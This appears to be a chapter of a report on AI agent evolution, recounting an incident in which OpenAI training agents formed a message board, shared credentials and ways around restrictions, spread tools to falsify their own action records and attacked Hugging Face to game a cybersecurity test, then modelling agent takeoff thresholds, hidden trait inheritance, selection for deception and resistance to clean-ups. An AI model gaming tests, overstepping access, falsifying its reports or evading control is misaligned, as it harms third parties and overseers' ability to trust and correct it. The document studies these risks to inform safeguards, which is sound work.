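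On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not obtain a file it needed left a note in a software store that many agents used, asking others to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. In early July, heavy activity crashed the store, and OpenAI's staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents taking a difficult cybersecurity test had created a new board. OpenAI's technical report says that the model behind most of this activity had been in training while the earlier board existed. Erasing that board removed the shared information, but the model's weights retained the habit of looking for such channels.

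*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the spread from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. More than 50 agents joined within hours. About 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents shared login details, tools and ways around restrictions. One set of tools, which let an agent falsify the record of its own actions, spread to about 7 per cent of the agents studied.

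The agents wanted to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the expected answers, but believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack gained them nothing.

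Hugging Face lost control of credentials and some internal data and got nothing in return, so it was clearly exploited. The agents were more cooperative with one another. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would help the others. A few acted as recruiters and pressed agents to volunteer if they had little working time left. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one model, but the test scored each agent separately, whereas selection in the colonies of cloned robots rewarded robots for their colony's success.

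OpenAI instead attributes the cooperation to training. It teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that they generalised this to unofficial channels. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating by probing the systems around them. This probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the model. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but confirming it would require a comparison model trained without those rewards. In this report's terms, the attack came from learning, because reinforcement changed one model's behaviour and its copies then learned from each other's discoveries.

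Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Others read the messages and refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". The peer's message had the same effect as an owner's permission, as in AgentWorm, although here no attacker had written it.

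The attack ended for several reasons. Activity fell on 12 and 13 July as many agents, including the main coordinators, reached the end of their runs having learned little about the scoring. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used language models to help detect the intrusion, closed the route the attackers had used, and replaced the affected credentials. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems until a security alert on 19 July led staff to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI could have acted sooner. One of its teams had seen activity on the message board in late May, and on 27 June staff linked an alert to the board but advised that the test did not need to stop.

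The numbers are less certain than they look, because Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which made mistakes in the analysis and had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In later tests, its normal product set-up could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

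### How many agents a takeoff would need

The number of agents running in the OpenAI incident depended on what the company had launched. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what would happen if agents could use stolen computers or credentials to start more agents. Suppose there are $N$ agents, and a fraction $\mu$ of them stop running in each interval. If every agent works alone, succeeds with probability $q$, and adds $\kappa$ agents on average when it does, the expected change per interval is

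$$N(\kappa q-\mu)$$

Whether this is positive does not depend on $N$. Ten such agents and ten thousand would grow or shrink at the same percentage rate.

Now suppose that all the agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability $p(N)$ and then adds $\kappa N$ agents. The expected change becomes

$$N[\kappa p(N)-\mu]$$

and the population grows when $p(N)$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. If a larger group is more likely to succeed, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it takes off. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. The self-copying molecules discussed earlier had one too, since they died out below a certain density even without parasites.

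To find out how $p$ might depend on $N$, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that searching one level deeper eliminates a fixed fraction of the remaining failures, but multiplies the work required. If the amount of useful work is proportional to the number of agents, the probability of failure falls as a power of $N$:

$$1-p(N)=(1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

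Here $p_0$ is the success rate of a group of size $N_0$, and $\beta$ measures how much collaboration helps. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_0\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an invented example, let $\kappa=0.5$ and $\mu=0.1$, so that growth requires a success rate above 0.2. Suppose that ten agents succeed 5 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, which makes $p(N)=1-0.95(N/10)^{-0.1}$. The critical size is then $10\times(0.95/0.8)^{10}$, or about 56 agents:

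| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | −7.5% |
| 30 | 14.9% | −2.6% |
| 56 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 24.5% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | +10.0% |

Ten or even 30 of these agents would appear safe in a test, but an exploit would be expected to spread among 100 identical agents. The threshold population size is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the losses to 0.2 raises it from 56 to about 990, while halving $\beta$ raises it to about 311.

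The model rests on these assumptions:

- All agents contribute to the same attempt, and their useful work grows in proportion to their number.
- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- Deeper search keeps eliminating the same fraction of failures, at a cost that rises exponentially.
- A success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, and the supply of computers and credentials never runs out.
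- The same fraction of agents stops running in every interval, however large the population becomes.
- $\kappa$ is larger than $\mu$, since otherwise even certain success would not make up for the losses.

The assumption of unlimited resources is the least realistic of these. Suppose the example has room for only 1,000 agents, and $\kappa$ falls in proportion as places fill up. The threshold then rises to about 67, and growth stops at about 420. Constant losses are doubtful too, because large groups are easier to notice. In the OpenAI incident, heavy activity crashed the software store and brought in the security team. Agents there also interfered with each other, so their useful work may have grown more slowly than their number.

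The equation gives only an average, which can mislead when a single success adds many agents. In the example, a group of 40 is below the threshold and shrinks on average. But in any interval it has a 17 per cent chance of a success, which would add 20 agents. About four would stop running in the same interval, so the group would reach the threshold.

The model does not explain why agents would try to multiply. A human attacker might direct them to, or they might do it out of a trained habit. The model does not include selection, because the mix of agents never changes. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that existing agents are near a threshold, and the data needed to estimate one are scarce. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers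 increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure the threshold again for each new generation of models.

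## How AI agents inherit from one another, and who selects them

Crawley and Tanaka's model adds agents without changing their traits. Selection can change a population only if new agents inherit some of the traits that got earlier ones copied. An AI agent can inherit traits through its instructions, memory, training data or weights, and these channels differ in how accurately they copy traits and who controls them.

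The Price equation, which comes from biology, separates the effect of selection from the effect of copying. Let $z$ be the value of a trait in an agent, $f$ the number of copies the agent leaves, and $z'$ the average value of the trait in those copies. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses a form of the equation in which the population average changes by

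$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\frac{\overline{f\,(z'-z)}}{\bar f}$$

The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term is the average difference in the trait between agents and their copies.

Suppose 20 per cent of agents carry an instruction that makes people copy them 1.5 times as often as other agents. Selection alone would raise the instruction's share to 27.3 per cent. But if 40 per cent of the copies lose the instruction, its share falls to 16.4 per cent. When the instruction is rare, it can spread only if fewer than a third of the copies lose it. Changes during copying can also favour a trait, and Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition to detect this bias.

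### What passes from one agent to another

| Channel | What passes on | How faithfully | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and skills | Text and code | Exactly as a file, loosely if a model rewrites it | Users, or agents that can install files |
| Shared memory | Notes that many agents read | Exactly as stored, but readers may interpret them differently | Any agent that can write to it |
| Copied weights | Everything the model learned in training | Exactly | Whoever holds the weights |
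| Training on another model's output | Part of its knowledge and behaviour | Partly, sometimes with traits nobody can see in the text | The developer who chooses the data |
| Design by an older model | A new program or training method | As closely as the designer chooses | Whoever controls the computers |

Text lets agents inherit what earlier agents learned. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. A new agent that receives those files starts with the earlier agent's improvements. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives this inheritance of acquired traits as one reason AI could evolve faster than living things.

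Shared memory can spread a trait without anyone copying an agent. One agent's note on the message board inside OpenAI could reach hundreds of other agents that were already running.

People also pass on altered weights by training a copied model further, attaching small sets of extra weights called adapters, or merging several models into one. Random alterations work less well. Hintze tested small models whose weights served as the genome and whose output was a program that copied and randomly altered those weights. The populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled.

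### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also teach another by writing the text that the other trains on. When Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small pre-trained model, the child learned to reproduce its parent's genome almost exactly but acquired only part of the parent's knowledge. The process took billions of tokens and days of computing, and Hintze considers it infeasible for large models at present.

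Training data can carry traits that are not apparent in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything else. A student model trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Harmful tendencies could also pass through numbers. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

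A short calculation suggests why the two models must be related. Let the student's weights be $\theta$ and the teacher's $\theta+\epsilon d$, where $\epsilon$ is small and $d$ is the direction in which the teacher differs. On any input, their outputs differ by about $\epsilon Jd$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes its weights by a positive multiple of $J^{\top}Jd$. The part of this change that lies along $d$ is proportional to

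$$d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd=\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher along $d$, and usually moves it closer, even if the data have nothing to do with owls. The argument does not apply if the student starts from unrelated weights, because the same weight may then have a different function in each model.

A developer who chooses the training data doesn't necessarily choose the traits that come with it. Filtering out suspicious words won't reliably prevent unintended traits, but using a teacher from a different model family may.

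### Random errors and deliberate revision

Hintze's experiments include both random mutation and deliberate design. The original genome and its descendants wrote 60 offspring genomes over three generations. Of these, 43 were exact copies, and none of the 17 altered ones reproduced. Hintze also gave nine leading language models a description of the rules and asked them to write a genome from scratch, with an error report after each failure. Within five attempts, five of the models had written a genome that produced children and grandchildren.

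Random mutation worked better when Hintze confined it to comment lines that set quantities such as the model's size and learning rate, so that an error could not break the program. In a population of 100, the proportion of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations, mainly because of two mutations. But random mutations occur regardless of their consequences. In an earlier run that selected parents only for fast replication, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

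Traits that nobody selects can also decay. One of Hintze's lineages evolved a perfect controller for a simple game in 107 steps. Another carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions about them correctly. A safety habit that no test checks could be lost the same way if copying is inexact.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that design and borrowing weaken natural selection. Designers can replace a system wholesale instead of changing it gradually, and they take ideas from many lineages, so no single line of descent accumulates small changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* emphasises the speed that borrowing allows. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. Similarly, a language model might identify a function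 it needs and find code that provides it.

Both arguments can be right. Borrowing makes it harder for selection to build up a set of traits that keeps one type of agent alive, but it helps a single skill or exploit spread through agents that otherwise have little in common.

Harris models the case in which AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing each design receives, which is its fitness. Designs never recur, so their history forms a branching tree, and fitness can fall to zero if each design produces a worse one. Long-run success depends on the growth of a design's whole line of descendants. Suppose design A's line doubles its computing in the first generation and then holds steady, while design B's line holds steady in the first generation and then grows by half in each later one. After three generations, A's line has 2 times its starting amount of computing,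 and B's has 2.25 times.

Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest value the designs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. The model leaves out communication between AIs, so it doesn't cover shared memories or borrowed skills. Deliberate revision may also stop producing improvements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops soon level off.

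### What copies of one model have in common

Companies can run thousands of copies of a single model. Since the copies have identical weights, selection among them can act only on what differs, such as their prompts, memories and tools. The weights change when developers train a new version, which can replace all the copies at once. Hintze writes that selection generally lowers mutation rates, and that a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its own rate to zero.

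If all the agents in a population run the same model, Hamilton's rule does not predict that these copies will help each other. The rule measures relatedness against the population average, and in such a population, helping another agent gives the shared weights no advantage over any rival. The cloned robots did help each other, but they were identical only within each colony, so their help favoured one genome over others.

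Suppose that 10 per cent of these agents have a prompt telling them to help others, and that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. If they help any agent that runs the same model, only 10 per cent of recipients have the prompt, the same share as in the whole population, so relatedness is zero and selection works against the prompt. If they can direct their help so that 70 per cent of recipients have it, relatedness is $(0.7-0.1)/(1-0.1)$, or about 0.67. The benefit weighted by relatedness is 2, which exceeds the helper's loss of 1, so the prompt can spread.

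Copies may still cooperate because their training gave them the same habits, as OpenAI believes happened in the attack on Hugging Face. They are also likely to share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on most of them.

### Whether competition makes AI selfish

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and will therefore tend to produce selfish systems. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary of the argument, competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents, which "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Animals can evolve altruism through kinship or reciprocity, but Hendrycks thought the conditions for this were unlikely to hold for AI systems more advanced than people.

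Boudry and Friederich replied in 2025 that Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits succeed. Dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and argue that AI is domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for killing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that people select AI for usefulness, and describes the main danger as sycophancy, where a system confirms its users' unrealistic beliefs.

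The arithmetic market supports the reply to Hendrycks, because what spread in the market depended on what it charged for. But it also supports a narrower version of Hendrycks's concern, because charging for output favoured wrong answers that no customer would want.

Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition. However, passengers and regulators can see a crash, and engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and its workings are opaque, but they see no reason why this should favour selfishness.

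In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits people and behaviour that serves the AI's own lineage, because the mixture produces more long-run growth than either alone.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two kinds of selection. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, what reproduces depends on success in an open environment, as it did in Tierra. The paper argues that AI development is moving toward the ecosystem scenario and that even breeding may not keep AI under control. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, unlike the traits farmers bred animals for, such as milk production.

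Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can run commands and send messages.

In July 2026, the journal PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case with a response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

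Ofria's experiment in Avida is better evidence of what breeders can miss, because the programs evolved to cheat a test even though Ofria controlled their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich had argued that an AI that hides selfish aims from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolves. But the Avida programs had no aims to hide, and variants that behaved differently in the test survived more often. Boudry and Friederich also expected designers to notice deception and select against it, but when Ofria varied the test, the programs evolved another way to pass it.

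Harris reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. For example, an honest design with an ability of 0.9 has a fitness of 0.9, while a deceptive design with an ability of 0.8 and a further 0.2 from deception has a fitness of 1.0. If offspring always have their parent's design, the ratio of deceptive to honest AIs grows about eightfold in 20 generations.

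Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the advantage of flattering or misleading an evaluator. It would not be enough by itself, because Ofria's test was already objective and the programs exploited the difference between the test and the world outside it.

Boudry also objects that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because the result does not affect its future copies. This is true if the model's weights and instructions stay fixed and its developers never learn how it performed. But training can make a model's future behaviour depend on what succeeded before. When El and Zou trained models on audience approval, the models usually produced more falsehoods.

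When people select AI for engagement, Boudry attributes the resulting harms to human aims such as profit. In El and Zou's experiment, people set up the selection, but nobody asked for falsehoods. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a related process in farming, in which people change a breed without intending to.

### When many people or agents do the selecting

Müller and colleagues argue that control is already dispersed, because anyone can copy and modify an open model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions succeed. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of growers bred crops for their own purposes. Such varied preferences could make AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type.

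In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see this as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. This makes the machine a breeder system, even though an AI produces the variation.

The breeder comparison fits less well when agents decide what to copy. A person who installs a skill is selecting it, though sometimes with poor information. When an agent installs a skill or saves another agent's message to its own instructions, the text spreads without a person approving it, so the agents' owners no longer control what the agents inherit, even though they may control how many run.

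### Whether imperfect control makes escape more likely

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduce without supervision could become a grave danger. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. Evolution requires variation, which exact copies lack, but changes to their prompts, memories or weights could supply it.

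Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to stop such agents will select for those that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, if each clean-up removes 90 per cent of ordinary agents but only half of a resistant type, the ratio of resistant to ordinary agents grows fivefold each time. A resistant type that starts at 1 per cent of the population would make up 56 per cent of the agents left after three clean-ups.

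But if no agents reproduced between clean-ups, only about 0.2 per cent of the original number would remain. The resistant type persists only if its survivors at least double before the next clean-up. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it removes agents faster than they reproduce, although each failure leaves a population that is harder to remove.

Boudry expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. However, parasites that did so would be hard to observe today. The replicator models are also less reassuring, because hosts in them often needed distance, compartments or recognition to survive strong parasites, and agents on open networks may lack all three.

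Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues less about practice than about theory. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that this leaves out the benefits lost by giving up a useful technology, but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Measuring whether agents can evolve

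Rana and Singh accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They would assess five properties of an AI system together with its tools and surroundings, most of which existing systems already have to some degree:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Agents can copy themselves or start new agents | Self-copying in safety tests |
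| Changes persist and pass on | A worm saved in an agent's standing instructions |
| Agents or their tools can vary | Continual Harness agents revising their own skills |
| Some variants do better than others | Skills that gain downloads and high ratings |
| Agents can act on outside systems | OpenClaw agents running commands and posting messages |

Developers of high-impact agents would have to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models. Before release, they would have to show that agents cannot acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and that people can revoke particular variants and shut them down. Lineage records would help investigators trace a harmful trait to its source, even if that source is a teacher model whose influence cannot be seen in the training data.

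These are mostly yes-or-no requirements, and Rana and Singh propose no numerical threshold. One possible measure is how many agents acquire a trait from each agent that has it. In the AgentWorm tests, the worm passed from one agent to the next by direct message 74 per cent of the time. If each infected agent messages two uninfected ones before its owner removes the worm, it causes an average of 1.48 new infections, and the worm spreads. If it messages only one, the average is 0.74 and the worm dies out.
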